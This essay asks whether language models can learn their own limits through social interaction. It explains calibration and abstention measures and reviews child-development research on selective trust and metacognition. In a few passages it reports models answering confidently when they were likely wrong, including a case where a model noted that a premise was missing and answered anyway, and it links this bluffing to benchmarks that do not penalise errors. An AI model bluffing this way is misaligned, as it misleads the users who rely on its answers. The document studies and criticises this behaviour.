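# Can language models learn their own limits through social interaction instead of direct supervision?

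## What does it mean for a person or a model to know its own limits?

Metacognition is monitoring one's own knowledge and thinking, and acting on what one finds. A student uses it when she senses that she has not followed a chapter and rereads it, and a witness uses it when he answers "I don't know". The witness's metacognition is explicit because he can report it. Hesitating or searching longer for an answer can reveal monitoring that a person could not put into words.

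Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often give a fluent wrong answer when "I don't know" would have been better. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, found no agreed definition of metacognition for these models and mixed results on how much of it current models have. Psychologists divide metacognition into monitoring and control, and both can be studied in a model without assuming anything about inner experience. Researchers can test monitoring by comparing a model's stated confidence with how often it is right, and control by observing what the model does when its confidence is low.

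Researchers usually teach a model its limits by marking its answers right or wrong and training it on those marks. Some psychologists think that children learn their limits partly by advising, questioning and judging other people. A model might likewise learn what it does not know by working with other agents, without anyone marking its confidence. Experiments can test whether this happens, but researchers first have to decide what would count as success.

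### Measuring self-knowledge

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. A flat version of the model attaches 60% confidence to every answer. A split version attaches 90% confidence to 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 30% to the other 50, of which 15 are right.

Both versions are perfectly calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence matches how often they are right at that confidence. But the flat version's confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to trust. The split version also has discrimination, because its confidence separates the answers it gets right from those it gets wrong. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, call this metacognitive sensitivity and warn psychologists against confusing it with bias, a person's general tendency to feel sure. Discrimination can also exist without calibration. Servajean and Servajean (2026),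 in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, imagine someone who gives 100% to every right answer and 99% to every wrong one, which separates the two perfectly but is far too confident about the wrong answers.

The oldest of the common measures comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed averaging the squared gap between the forecast and what happened:

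Brier score = (1/N) Σ (fᵢ − cᵢ)²

Here fᵢ is the stated probability of being right on question i, and cᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better. (Brier's original score sums over both outcomes, rain and no rain, so it ranges from 0 to 2, while the form above ranges from 0 to 1.) If the true chance of being right is p, the expected score is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which is smallest when f = p, so a forecaster cannot improve the expected score by stating a probability above or below p.

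The flat version has a Brier score of 0.24 and the split version 0.15. Fleming and Lau describe a decomposition of the score into O + C − R. O is the variance of the outcomes, which is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for both versions. C is the calibration error, which is zero for both. R, the resolution, measures how far the success rate at each confidence level departs from the overall success rate. It is 0 for the flat version and 0.09 for the split one, which accounts for the difference in their scores. A single Brier score therefore mixes calibration with discrimination and with ability at the task.

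To isolate discrimination, researchers use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. One picks a confidence cut-off and plots the share of right answers above it against the share of wrong answers above it, then repeats this for every cut-off and takes the area under the resulting curve. The area has a simple reading:

AUROC = P(f_right > f_wrong) + ½ P(f_right = f_wrong)

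AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The flat version produces only ties, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as chance. In the split version, pairing each of the 60 right answers with each of the 40 wrong ones gives 2,400 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 1,575 of them and ties in 750, so the AUROC is (1,575 + 375)/2,400, or about 0.81.

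The practical use of confidence is selective prediction: answering only the questions on which it is high enough. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, describe a selective predictor as a pair, a function f that answers and a function g that returns 1 to let the answer through or 0 to withhold it. Two quantities describe the result:

coverage = the share of questions answered = E[g(x)]

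risk = the error rate among the answers given = E[ℓ(f(x), y) g(x)] / E[g(x)]

The loss ℓ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Lowering the cut-off raises coverage and usually raises risk, and plotting risk against coverage gives the risk–coverage curve. The area under the curve, AURC = ∫ r(c) dc from 0 to 1, where r(c) is the risk at coverage c, summarizes it in one number. At full coverage both versions have a risk of 40%. At half coverage the flat version must in effect choose its fifty questions at random, so its risk stays at 40%, while the split version keeps its fifty confident answers and its risk falls to 10%.

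The table also includes an overconfident version, which sorts the questions the same way as the split version but reports 100% and 99% instead of 90% and 30%.

| Version | Brier score | AUROC | Right at half coverage | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat (60% always) | 0.24 | 0.50 | 60% | 0.40 |
| Split (90% or 30%) | 0.15 | 0.81 | 90% | 0.19 |
| Overconfident (100% or 99%) | 0.39 | 0.81 | 90% | 0.19 |

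The overconfident version has the worst Brier score, but it ties for the best score on every measure that depends only on the order of the answers.

Comparing any of these numbers across models requires care. Discrimination tends to rise with skill at the task, so a model may get a better AUROC simply by becoming better at the questions. Psychologists account for this with meta-d′, the task sensitivity an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. They divide it by d′, the sensitivity the person actually showed. A ratio of 0.7 means that 30% of the evidence behind the decision did not inform the confidence rating. Servajean and Servajean applied the method to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three two-choice language tasks. All three models showed real but less than ideal self-assessment on every task. The method suits two-choice tasks, but most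 research on language models uses open questions and reports AUROC.

Models are also hard to compare when they answer different shares of the questions. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that answers 5% of questions, 99% of them correctly, with one that answers 80%, 90% of them correctly. Over the whole set, the first gives fewer wrong answers (0.05% against 8%), while the second gives more right ones (72% against 4.95%). These figures don't show which model better judges when to answer, since the second might also reach 99% accuracy if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about. A fair comparison measures how often each model's answers are wrong when both answer the same share of questions (risk at equal coverage).

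### Detecting ignorance and admitting it

Abstention is declining to answer because the answer would probably be wrong or cannot be known. A hedge is an answer given with a signal that it may be wrong. Both are behaviors, and they depend on the stakes as well as on the model's self-monitoring.

On an exam that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a blank and −L for an error, a candidate with probability p of being right gains by answering only if p − (1 − p)L > 0, that is, if p > L/(1 + L). With no penalty, any chance of being right makes guessing better than leaving a blank. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that models bluff largely because most popular benchmarks don't penalize errors. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than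 three quarters of them wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which abstained more and made many fewer errors.

On the 100 questions, both the flat and the split version should answer everything if there is no penalty for wrong answers, and each scores 60. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, the threshold becomes 75%. The flat version now abstains on all 100 questions and scores 0, while the split version answers fifty and scores 45 − 15 = 30. Neither version has learned anything about itself between the two tests. A tester who counted only the "I don't know"s would conclude that the flat version had become the more self-aware of the two, when in fact the split version is.

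People can mislead a tester in the same way. Fleming and Lau describe a subject who reports low confidence in every answer out of shyness rather than a lack of insight.

A model can detect that it lacks the information to answer a question without admitting it. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, problems that lacked a necessary premise. A second model read the steps and judged whether the first had noticed the gap. After ordinary reinforcement learning on such problems, one Qwen3 model noticed the gap in 77.8% of cases and abstained in 63.6%, so in at least 14% of cases it wrote that something was missing and then answered anyway.

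In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the same gap inside ten smaller models. Just before the first word of each reply, they compared the model's strongest tendency to begin an answer with its strongest tendency to begin an abstention. The difference separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a mean AUROC of 0.811, but it still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable ones. The researchers call this a failure of control, not of knowledge. These two figures alone do not establish that, since any threshold on a signal with an AUROC of 0.81 will misclassify some questions. Better evidence comes from a small classifier they trained on the activity of the components involved. It made the decision to answer or abstain 12.2 percentage points more accurate, so the models held usable information that their replies did not reflect.

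Both experiments concern questions that nobody could answer as posed, rather than questions that a particular model will get wrong. They still show that a low abstention rate is weak evidence of poor monitoring. Training can therefore raise the rate without improving the monitoring, and a study that reports only abstentions can't show whether the monitoring improved.

### Where the label goes

Direct supervision is training in which someone scores the model's own confidence, answer or abstention against whether it was right. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) give a clear example in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*. They had a model attempt each question five times and labeled the question "self-solve" if enough attempts succeeded and "delegate" if not. Then they trained the model to predict the label before attempting an answer. In the reinforcement-learning version,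 the model received +1 for a prediction that matched the label and −1 for any other prediction.

Even a label this direct can teach the wrong thing. One model, trained to imitate explanations from a stronger teacher, chose "self-solve" on 82.4% of mathematics questions and could solve 81.8%. That is nearly perfect as an overall estimate, but its individual decisions were right only 79.0% of the time, less than the 81.8% it would have achieved by always choosing "self-solve". The version trained with reinforcement learning made the right decision 87.8% of the time.

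In social supervision, the training signal comes from how well an interaction between agents turned out, with no label on any one agent's confidence. The term is from Eisenstein, Aghajani and colleagues (2025), in *Don't lie to your friends*, who trained copies of one model to answer questions as a team with a shared reward, a method they call collaborative self-play. The reward for a whole exchange was

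r = Score(y, y*) − δ × Effort

where y is the team's final answer, y* the correct answer, Effort the number of searches the team made, and δ a small cost per search. The correct answer is in the formula, so this is not learning without ground truth. What the formula lacks is any term for whether a team member was right to hedge. If a helper hedges on a bad answer, and the agent that asked therefore picks a better one from another helper, the reward goes up and the hedge shares in it. A hedge that changes nothing earns nothing.

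For comparison, Eisenstein and colleagues also trained the model alone, using labels that paired confident answers with high scores and hedged answers with low ones. Both conditions used correct answers, but only the model trained alone had them applied to its confidence. A stricter test of learning through social interaction would use tasks with no answer key, which they name as a next step.

### Four claims in one hypothesis

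The idea that a model can learn its limits through social interaction contains four claims, and evidence for one can easily be mistaken for evidence for the others.

Interaction has to improve self-assessment, not just answers or manners, and these are easy to confuse even under direct supervision. Zhang and colleagues examined TruthRL, a method that rewards a model for right answers, penalises it for wrong ones, and scores abstention in between. When both answered the same share of questions, the trained model made fewer errors than the original model with an outside filter on its answers. But about 84% of the questions the trained model declined were ones the original model would have got wrong, and a good filter picked out such questions just as well. The remaining advantage came from better answers. Social training needs the same check to separate gains in self-assessment from gains in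 accuracy.

The gain must also reflect knowledge of one's own abilities. Much of what makes a question hard is the same for most models or people. Nearly everyone would struggle to recall an obscure date, for example. If the fifty low-confidence questions in the example are hard for every model, the split version may have learned only to recognize hard questions. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) similarly argues that existing abstention methods do not distinguish a fault in the question from a limit of the model's own knowledge or reasoning. A stronger result would be evidence of privileged knowledge, which is information about one's own chance of being right that an outside observer cannot recover.

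The skill also has to show solo transfer, which means the model still uses it when working alone. In a team, a model can succeed by learning which partner to defer to, or by hedging whenever someone else can search, but neither habit helps without the team. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore tested their model by itself, without the option of asking others.

The last aspect is durability, which is whether the skill survives over time, on new topics and after further training. Self-knowledge is unusual among skills because the abilities it describes can change. When Yang and colleagues trained models to output only the label "self-solve" or "delegate", the models kept on average only 33.7% of their original performance in mathematics and 19.9% in science. A model that had perfectly learned its old limits would then have been badly wrong about its new ones, so they measured every model's abilities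 again after training. Likewise, a model that has learned to abstain on chemistry and is then taught chemistry has to stop abstaining.

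## Do children who judge others well also judge themselves well?

Training a model to judge other agents can teach it about itself only if the two kinds of judgment have something in common. Psychologists have looked for such a link in children, who need both kinds early. A preschooler cannot work out for herself what a spoon is called or where her kidneys are, so she has to rely on other people, some of whom will be wrong.

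### Whom children believe

In *Trust in Testimony*, Koenig, Clément and Harris (2004) introduced 3- and 4-year-olds to two informants who named familiar objects, one correctly and the other wrongly. For a ball, one might say "ball" and the other "dog". The informants then offered new names for objects the children couldn't name. Children who could say which informant had been reliable preferred that informant's new names. Psychologists call this preference selective trust. The children couldn't check the new names against anything they knew, so they could judge them only by each informant's record.

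*You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before* (Brosseau-Liard, Cassels and Birch, 2014) tested how 96 children aged 4 and 5 weigh a speaker's confidence against her past accuracy. Half of the children first watched two women talk about familiar animals. One was hesitant but right, shrugging and saying "I guess" as she explained that whales live in the water. The other confidently said that whales live in the ground. The two women then disagreed about animals the children did not know, with the first still hesitant and the second still confident.

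Children who had not seen the first part sided with the confident woman on 59% of trials, compared with 40.5% for those who had. The older children accounted for most of that difference. Among children who had seen the women's record, the younger half (up to about five years and one month) split evenly, while the older half followed the confident woman only 32% of the time. This age difference remained when the researchers left out the children who could not recall who had been right, so forgetting does not explain it.

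Judging whether someone else is well calibrated seems harder. Brosseau-Liard and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which two witnesses to an accident each got one fact right and one wrong. One witness sounded confident both times, and the other only when she was right. Adults later believed the witness whose confidence had matched her accuracy, unless they were doing a distracting task at the same time. Children of 5 and 6 believed the one who always sounded sure, so a speaker who admits a justified doubt loses credibility with listeners like these.

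Researchers disagree about how much understanding lies behind selective trust. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes has proposed that children simply pay more attention to a speaker whose words match what they see, and so learn more from her afterwards. Schütte, Mani and Behne (2020), in *Retrospective inferences in selective trust*, tested this by reversing the usual order. Their 42 five-year-olds first heard two speakers use the same new word for different objects, and only later found out which speaker named familiar things correctly. 69% chose the reliable speaker's object, and 16 of those 29 children gave her reliability as their reason. Greater attention to the reliable speaker can't explain their choice, because it could only have arisen after they had heard the new word.

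Aboody, Huey and Jara-Ettinger (2022), in *Preschoolers decide who is knowledgeable, who to inform, and who to trust*, also credit preschoolers with a causal understanding of how knowledge relates to action. Blakey, Rafetseder and colleagues (2021), in *Development of strategic social information seeking*, are less convinced, because the usual experiment itself teaches the child to associate one informant with success, so a simple bias could produce the result. They gave 218 children aged 3 to 8 a locked box and a choice of four demonstrators. A demonstrator's usefulness depended on which box he or she had, not on the demonstrator's age or gender. Older children chose better, and the 7- and 8-year-olds did particularly well.

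This dispute bears on whether judging others could teach self-knowledge. A child who has worked out why Anna is usually right might have learned something she could apply to her own answers, whereas merely coming to prefer Anna to Beth would teach her nothing of that kind.

### How the two skills could be linked

According to simulation theory, we judge other people by imagining ourselves in their place. To decide whether a classmate will remember a word, a child would imagine trying to remember it, notice how sure she feels, and assume the classmate has the same chance. *Are children’s judgments of another’s accuracy linked to their metacognitive confidence judgments?* (Baer, Malik and Odic, 2021) reviews some evidence for this. Adults and children predict other people's learning better if they have first predicted their own. People who once learned a piece of trivia and then forgot it also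 tend to overestimate how many of their peers know it, as they would if they relied on their own sense of familiarity.

If simulation theory is right, self-monitoring comes first, and training it should improve children's judgments of others. Practice at judging others is less likely to improve self-knowledge, because it would help only if it made children consult their own confidence more carefully, and they can learn who is reliable without doing that.

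The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues instead that we know our own minds by applying to ourselves the same mindreading ability we use on other people. A person concludes that she is unsure partly by noticing that she hesitated, much as she would with somebody else. If he is right, training a child to judge what other people know should help her judge what she knows herself, especially when the same cues, such as a slow answer or a worried look, are available in both cases. Of the accounts here, this one is the most encouraging for teaching self-knowledge through social interaction.

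Baer and colleagues set out to test a simpler idea, that both judgments depend on understanding the task. They combined simulation theory with signal detection theory, which treats every perception as noisy. Suppose two shapes differ in size by d, and a child's impression of that difference varies from one look to the next with standard deviation σ. Then

P(she picks the larger shape) = Φ(d/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The ratio d/σ determines how often she is right, and it should also determine how sure she feels. If she judges another child's drawing by imagining the comparison herself, the same σ limits that judgment too. Practice at judging either oneself or others should then improve both, provided that it makes σ smaller. But the improvement should stay within that one task, and it should vanish once researchers allow for how well the child compares sizes. For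 a language model, the equivalent would be a gain in accuracy that looks like a gain in self-knowledge.

Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich have defended a fourth possibility, that the two abilities are independent. If so, training one would not change the other.

### Four experiments with drawings and blobs

Baer and colleagues needed two tests that used the same perceptual skill. To test how well children judge others, they showed them photographs of two contestants in a drawing contest, along with three of each contestant's attempts to copy a shape at its exact size. One contestant's copies were off by a factor of 1.2 (120% or 83% of the proper size), and the other's by a factor of 2. Children answered three questions about each of four pairs of contestants. They chose the winner (Winner), said which contestant they would ask for help in a drawing contest of their own (Ask), and guessed which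 of two new drawings was closer to a target that a pretend computer glitch had hidden (Endorse).

To test how well children judge themselves, researchers showed them two questions side by side, each asking whether a yellow or a blue blob was larger. In an easy question one blob might be 3.3 times the size of the other, and in a hard one only 1.05 times. The child chose which question she wanted to answer and then answered it. Because she had to choose between the two, being confident in general could not help her, so the test measures discrimination and not calibration. Some children reliably picked the harder question, often because they wanted a challenge. The researchers reversed these children's scores because they could evidently tell which question was harder.

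The researchers also tried to limit their use of words such as "know" and "think". Earlier studies often relied on these words in both tasks, so a child who understood them better might have done well on both for that reason alone.

The first experiment gave 80 children aged 4 to 7 confidence questions about area, numbers of dots, and facial expressions. The researchers expected judgments of the contestants to correlate only with confidence about area, but they found no correlation with any of the three. Suspecting that 45 confidence questions had tired the children, they kept only the 15 about area for the second experiment and found a correlation. In the third, children answered both questions of a pair before choosing the answer they were more sure of, which let the researchers measure each child's skill at comparing areas. This time there was no correlation. They then calculated that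 129 children would give them a 90% chance of detecting the Winner correlation from the second experiment, tested 132, and did not find it.

The table gives the correlation between children's confidence choices and their answers to each question about the contestants, after controlling for age.

| Experiment | Children | Chose between questions | Winner | Ask | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
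| 1 | 80 | Before answering | −0.08 | −0.05 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 81 | Before answering | 0.29 | 0.36 | −0.02 |
| 3 | 81 | After answering | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 132 | Before answering | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.03 |
| All | 374 | | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

A non-significant result can mean that there is no link or that the experiment was too small to find one. Baer and colleagues therefore computed Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The pooled data gave moderate evidence against a link, with ratios of 5.7 to 1 for Winner, 3.6 to 1 for Ask and 5.1 to 1 for Endorse. With 374 children, the 95% interval around the largest pooled correlation runs from about −0.03 to 0.17.

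The shared-task account also implies that children who compare areas more precisely should be better at judging the contestants, but the third and fourth experiments did not support this. When the researchers entered age and skill at comparing areas into a regression together, skill predicted none of the three answers. Age did predict the choice of winner, which suggests that both abilities simply improve with age.

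The tests worked reasonably well. Across the four experiments, children picked the better contestant as the winner 49% of the time at age 4 and 88% at age 7, and they chose the easier question or surer answer 63% of the time at age 4 and 74% at age 7. Four-year-olds were therefore at chance when judging the contestants but above chance when judging their own answers. Carruthers's account would lead us to expect the reverse, or at least that the two abilities would appear together. Baer and colleagues raise a possible reply for him, which is that the contestants appeared only in photographs, so children could not see them hesitate or frown, whereas they had plenty of such cues about themselves.

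A child who thought it fair to give each contestant a turn at winning would also have scored badly without misjudging anyone. And four pairs of contestants make a coarse measure of any one child. Noise of this kind shrinks a correlation according to the formula

r(observed) = r(true) × √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B)

If each test had a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.3 would show up as 0.15, which the pooled data do not rule out. But the data count heavily against the strong link the researchers predicted.

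The confidence test has another limit, which matters more for language models than for the researchers' purpose. A question in which one blob is 3.3 times the size of the other is easier for almost everyone. A child could pick it by judging how hard the questions are for people in general, without knowing where she in particular goes wrong. So the experiments do not show whether children who judge others well also have this more personal kind of self-knowledge.

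### Infants who trust the wrong teacher

The best-known contrary result comes from Kuzyk, Grossman and Poulin-Dubois (2020), in *Knowing who knows*. They had a speaker name familiar objects correctly for some infants and wrongly for others, then tested whether the infants would learn a new word from her. A separate task measured the infants' confidence in their own knowledge. Infants who lacked confidence were more inclined to accept the new word from the unreliable speaker.

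Baer and colleagues describe the same result in different terms. The infants were 18 months old, and their confidence was measured by how long they persisted at a task. In this account, the infants who learned from the unreliable speaker were those who kept trying at impossible tasks, and so monitored themselves poorly. But lacking confidence is not the same as monitoring oneself poorly. An infant who knows little and senses it has good reason to listen to whoever is talking. *I Know That I Know*, an earlier conference poster by Kuzyk, Delisle and Poulin Dubois (2018), reports that 18-month-olds were more willing to learn from a *reliable* source when they were uncertain. If uncertain infants rely on any speaker, reliable or not, the link has more to do with wanting information than with judging people.

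Baer and colleagues also suspect that some infants may seek out as much information as they can, which would make them persist longer and trust adults more. Such a bias would produce the correlation even if self-monitoring and the judgment of others were unrelated. Baer and colleagues had children choose between two options in both tests partly to remove biases like this.

However, they take biases seriously. A child has to decide how sure she must be before she stops asking, and how accurate another person must be before she believes them. They suggest that one process might set both thresholds, even if the signals of her own accuracy and other people's arise separately. In that case, learning to demand more of others might make a child readier to say "I don't know" without making her better at telling which of her answers are wrong.

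### Mindreading and the skip button

Trusting the right informant is only one way of judging what others know. The standard test of mindreading is the false-belief task, in which a child must predict, for instance, that someone will look for a toy where she left it and not where it was moved in her absence. Bernard, Proust and Clément (2015), in *Procedural Metacognition and False Belief Understanding in 3- to 5-Year-Old Children*, gave 82 children three such tasks and a self-monitoring test, which used twelve pictures broken into mosaics of varying coarseness. Children pressed a green button if they knew what a picture showed and a red one to skip it. Later they had to name all twelve.

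The children accepted 53.5% of the pictures and named 71% of those correctly. They could name only 7% of the pictures they had skipped. In selective prediction terms, skipping cut their error rate from roughly 59% at full coverage to 29% at about half coverage. The 3-year-olds chose which pictures to skip as well as the 5-year-olds did, although they passed only 35% of the false-belief questions, compared with 75% for the older group. Across all the children, the correlation between skipping and false-belief scores was 0.08. Baer and colleagues report that a later study of German and Japanese children also found no correlation.

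These children could evidently act on their uncertainty without much grasp of other people's beliefs, which is a difficulty for Carruthers's view. His defenders could answer that pressing a skip button needs only a feeling of difficulty, and that mindreading is needed when a child has to *report* what she does not know. Bernard and colleagues allow something close to this, suggesting that the nonverbal skill may come first and be a precondition for the explicit one. In this study too, the coarser mosaics were harder for everyone, so a child could skip them without knowing anything particular to herself.

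*Do I know what they know?* (2023) tested selective trust and metacognition together in preschoolers. Neither metacognitive monitoring nor control was related to selective trust in either of its two experiments. Selective trust was related to understanding other people's beliefs in the second experiment and in the combined sample. *Theory of mind selectively predicts preschoolers’ knowledge-based selective word learning* found a similar link among 65 children aged 3 and 4. Those who did better on mindreading tasks were more inclined to learn words from an accurate informant, but not from a physically strong one. Judging whom to believe therefore seems to draw on understanding other minds, but not noticeably on metacognition.

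Even judging others may not be a single skill. *Savvy or Haphazard?*, a series of studies with 176 children aged 3 to 6, compared how well children used three cues: an informant's past accuracy, her confidence, and whether she had seen the relevant thing. Children's performance was mostly uncorrelated across the three. If scores on two tests of judging others are barely correlated, it is not surprising that neither correlates with scores on a test of judging oneself.

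### Which comes first?

Following the same children over time might show which ability develops first. In *Thinking about thinking*, Symeonidou, Doherty and Ross (2025) tested 52 Scottish children three times from the age of 3 or 4. At the first test, 80% passed the metacognition task and 19% passed the mindreading tasks. Early metacognition also predicted later mindreading through inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an obvious response. The researchers take this as support for a version of simulation theory in which children first reflect on their own minds and then learn to set their own view aside.

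Their metacognition score makes the order in which the two abilities develop less certain than it looks. Children picked one of two blurred pictures and said whether they were sure. Symeonidou and colleagues describe the score as the share of "sure" answers that were right minus the share that were wrong, and anything above zero counted as a pass. A child who got seven trials out of ten right, which was about average, and said "sure" every time would score 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 and pass without monitoring their own certainty. Metacognition also predicted later mindreading, and that result does not depend on the pass mark, but the same researchers did not find it in Japanese children.

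*Knowing minds* (Kloo et al., 2020) followed 67 children from the age of two and a half and found a link in the opposite direction. Children who were better at perspective taking and false-belief tasks had more insight into the limits of their own knowledge at five years and nine months, even after the researchers controlled for verbal intelligence and executive abilities. Carruthers would predict this result. But the study measured metacognition only at the end, so it cannot show whether early self-knowledge predicts later mindreading equally well.

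### Why a correlation would not settle it

Even if Baer and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.3 in all four experiments, it would not follow that judging others teaches self-knowledge. Two skills that each correlate 0.5 with age and are otherwise unrelated will correlate 0.25 with each other. Controlling for age removes that overlap, but not any overlap due to vocabulary, attention or the wish to please the experimenter. Even a correlation that remained after controlling for all of these could arise because self-knowledge helps children judge others, as simulation theorists expect.

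The lack of a correlation is also weaker evidence than it may seem. Baer and colleagues count it against the cultural origins hypothesis, which holds that children learn metacognition from other people. If the hypothesis were true, they argue, children who are good at choosing teachers should have become good at metacognition. But a child with attentive parents may learn a great deal from them without being good at choosing between strangers in a drawing contest. And if nearly every child gets enough practice with other people to acquire the skill, the remaining differences between children will have other causes, even though the practice was essential. Similarly, literate adults differ in reading speed for many reasons, few of which have to do with whether anyone taught them to read.

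To test whether one skill teaches another, researchers have to change the first and measure the second. Helming, O'Madagain and Tomasello (2024) did something like this on a small scale. They had 77 children aged 3 and 5 make a judgment and then watch a puppet judge the same situation. Children of both ages went back to check their evidence more often when the puppet disagreed with them, so the disagreement made them treat their own belief as possibly mistaken. Differences in vocabulary or temperament cannot explain the effect, because the researchers controlled what the puppet said.

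It did so while the puppet was there. Finding out whether a child who has met a lot of disagreement later doubts right answers when she is alone would take a longer experiment. One group of children would practice judging informants, and another would spend the same time on the same questions without informants. Nobody would tell the children whether their own confidence was justified. Both groups would then work alone on new questions, and the researchers would compare how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones among children who were equally accurate.

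## Does human self-knowledge begin in talking to other people?

Even if children who judge others well are no better than average at judging themselves, they may still have learned metacognition from other people. Heyes, Bang and colleagues (2020) call this idea the cultural origins hypothesis in *Knowing Ourselves Together*. They compare explicit metacognition to reading, which teachers build out of abilities that evolved for other purposes, such as recognizing small objects. They think children likewise acquire explicit metacognition from the people around them, who often pass it on without intending to.

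They accept that some self-monitoring is probably innate. Their claim covers only conscious monitoring that relies on working memory, and so gets worse when a person has to do something else at the same time. This can differ sharply from automatic monitoring. *The role of metacognition in human social interactions* (Frith, 2012) describes an experiment in which researchers secretly corrected some of skilled typists' errors on the screen and inserted others. The typists slowed down after their real errors but not after the inserted ones. Yet many of them accepted the blame for the inserted errors and did not notice the corrections. Their reports must therefore have drawn on something besides the automatic signal, which leaves open the possibility that conscious monitoring is partly learned.

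### Learning to read a feeling

According to Heyes and colleagues, a child has to learn to tell uncertainty apart from her other feelings, work out what it means, and communicate it.

Someone who is afraid of a bear should not mistake her fear for doubt about whether she saw one. People do make this kind of mistake. In one experiment, briefly flashing a disgusted face at people shifted their confidence in an unrelated perceptual judgment. In another, beta blockers, which may dampen bodily arousal, made people's confidence a better guide to whether they were right. These results show that people have something to learn about telling such feelings apart, but not that they learn it from other people. Heyes and colleagues support that second claim with everyday examples, not experiments. A coach tells a nervous athlete that she is "keyed up" so that she does not take her racing heart as a sign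 that she is unprepared. In peek-a-boo, an infant is surprised both when a face appears and when it vanishes, but she can be certain of the face only while she sees it. The game separates surprise from certainty, and the adult uses different words for the moments of certainty and uncertainty.

The evidence is better for learning what a feeling means. People often take the ease of processing something, which psychologists call fluency, as a sign that it is familiar or true, and this can mislead them. In a test of eyewitness memory, people tried to recognize faces they had studied. Brightening the photographs made people less accurate but more confident.

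This trust in ease might be innate, but people can unlearn it. When researchers exposed participants to false statements that were easy to process and true ones that were difficult, the participants began to treat ease as a sign of falsehood. In a similar experiment, where new items were easy to process and familiar ones hard, people came to treat ease as a sign that an item was new. Telling people that easy answers are often wrong may also change how they interpret ease. Some teachers do this when they prepare children for multiple-choice tests, warning them to reread any question that seems to have an obvious answer.

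Heyes and colleagues count the laboratory experiments as cultural learning because the experimenters knew the rule and arranged the materials to convey it. This stretches the idea of cultural learning, because the participants learned from a pattern of outcomes and would presumably have learned as much from a pattern that nobody had designed. Heyes and colleagues themselves propose comparing feedback from a visible person with feedback that an experimenter arranges behind the scenes. The participants had also used ease as a cue long before they came to the laboratory, so reversing its meaning there shows that the meaning can change, but not where the original meaning came from.

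### Agreeing on what "sure" means

Communicating uncertainty takes some coordination. If Anna says "sure" when she has an 85% chance of being right and Ben says it at 75%, they will give each other's opinions the wrong weight. Frith describes experiments in which pairs of adults had to solve this problem. Two displays of six striped patches appeared one after the other, and in one display a single patch differed slightly in contrast. Each partner decided alone which display contained the odd patch, and if they disagreed, they talked and made a joint choice. The joint choices were more accurate than the better partner's own choices.

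Frith and his collaborators explained this by supposing that partners share their confidence. Let σ be the noise in a person's perception and s = 1/σ their precision. If each partner reports an impression divided by their own σ, and the pair goes with the larger total, then

s(pair) = (s₁ + s₂)/√2

Together, two equally good partners are 1.41 times as precise as either alone. But if one partner is less than about 0.41 times as precise as the other, the pair does worse than the better partner alone, because the weaker partner's confidence counts for too much. Pairs did lose their advantage when the researchers added noise to one partner's display.

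Each pair also developed its own scale of confidence. One ranged from "sure" to "totally unsure", and another from "saw it well" to "only saw a blank". The faster a pair settled on a small set of phrases, the more it gained from working together. Pairs who talked but got no feedback on who had been right improved more slowly, but by their second session of 128 trials they had the same advantage as those who got it. Pairs who got feedback but could not talk had no advantage.

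People who had worked with a partner also improved more at making the initial choice alone than people who had done the task without interacting. This is a kind of solo transfer, and it happened without anyone scoring their confidence. Their perception improved, but Frith leaves open whether their metacognition did too. We can't tell from the experiments, because they didn't measure how well each person's private confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

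Heyes and colleagues admit that this part of their hypothesis is the least surprising, since few would doubt that people learn *how* to express confidence from others. A person can learn what people around them mean by "fairly sure" and still be a poor judge of when to say it.

### Learned from others, or shaped by culture?

The weaker of the hypothesis's two claims is that people acquire explicit metacognition through cultural learning. Heyes and colleagues define cultural learning as learning in which the knowledge a learner gains from another person resembles, and depends on, what that person knows. By this definition, a child who monitors herself more carefully because someone is watching has not learned culturally.

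Heyes and colleagues regard education and training as their most compelling evidence. Schoolchildren learn more from texts and in mathematics after teachers show them how to set goals, question themselves and interpret difficulty. Carpenter and colleagues gave adults feedback on their confidence in a perceptual task, and the adults' calibration improved both in that task and in a memory task. Other researchers randomly assigned people to mindfulness meditation or nutrition advice, and in a memory test afterwards the meditators' confidence was a better guide to which of their answers were right.

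People can therefore teach metacognition, at least to those who already have some, but these experiments do not show where the basic ability came from. Carpenter's training was also direct supervision, because the feedback scored the learners' confidence. It gives little reason to expect the same gains from conversation in which nobody scores confidence.

Practice alone may not be enough for young children, however. *Anchoring Effect of Performance Feedback on Accuracy of Metacognitive Monitoring* reviews research in which preschoolers remained overconfident over several test sessions, whereas older children and adults tend to become underconfident with practice. Preschoolers may need other people to help them judge their own performance, but it is equally possible that they are not yet mature enough to learn from their mistakes.

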